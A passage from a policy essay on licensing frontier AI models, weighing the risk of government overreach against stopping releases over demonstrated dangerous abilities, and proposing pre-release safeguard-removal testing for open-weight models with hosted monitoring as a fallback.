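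These protections would not stop a determined government from inventing a national security emergency, and a licensing agency would give it influence over every leading developer at once. This serious drawback is a reason to keep the power narrow. Officials should be able to stop a release because the model has demonstrated a dangerous ability, but not because they dislike its opinions or its maker.

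A badly designed licence would hurt open-weight developers most, because continuing duties like those in California's vetoed SB 1047 would amount to a ban on open weights. A fairer licence for open releases would depend on what the developer can do before release, including testing the model after deliberately removing its safeguards. A model that passed could be released openly, while one that failed might still be safe enough to host, with monitoring and the option of switching it off.
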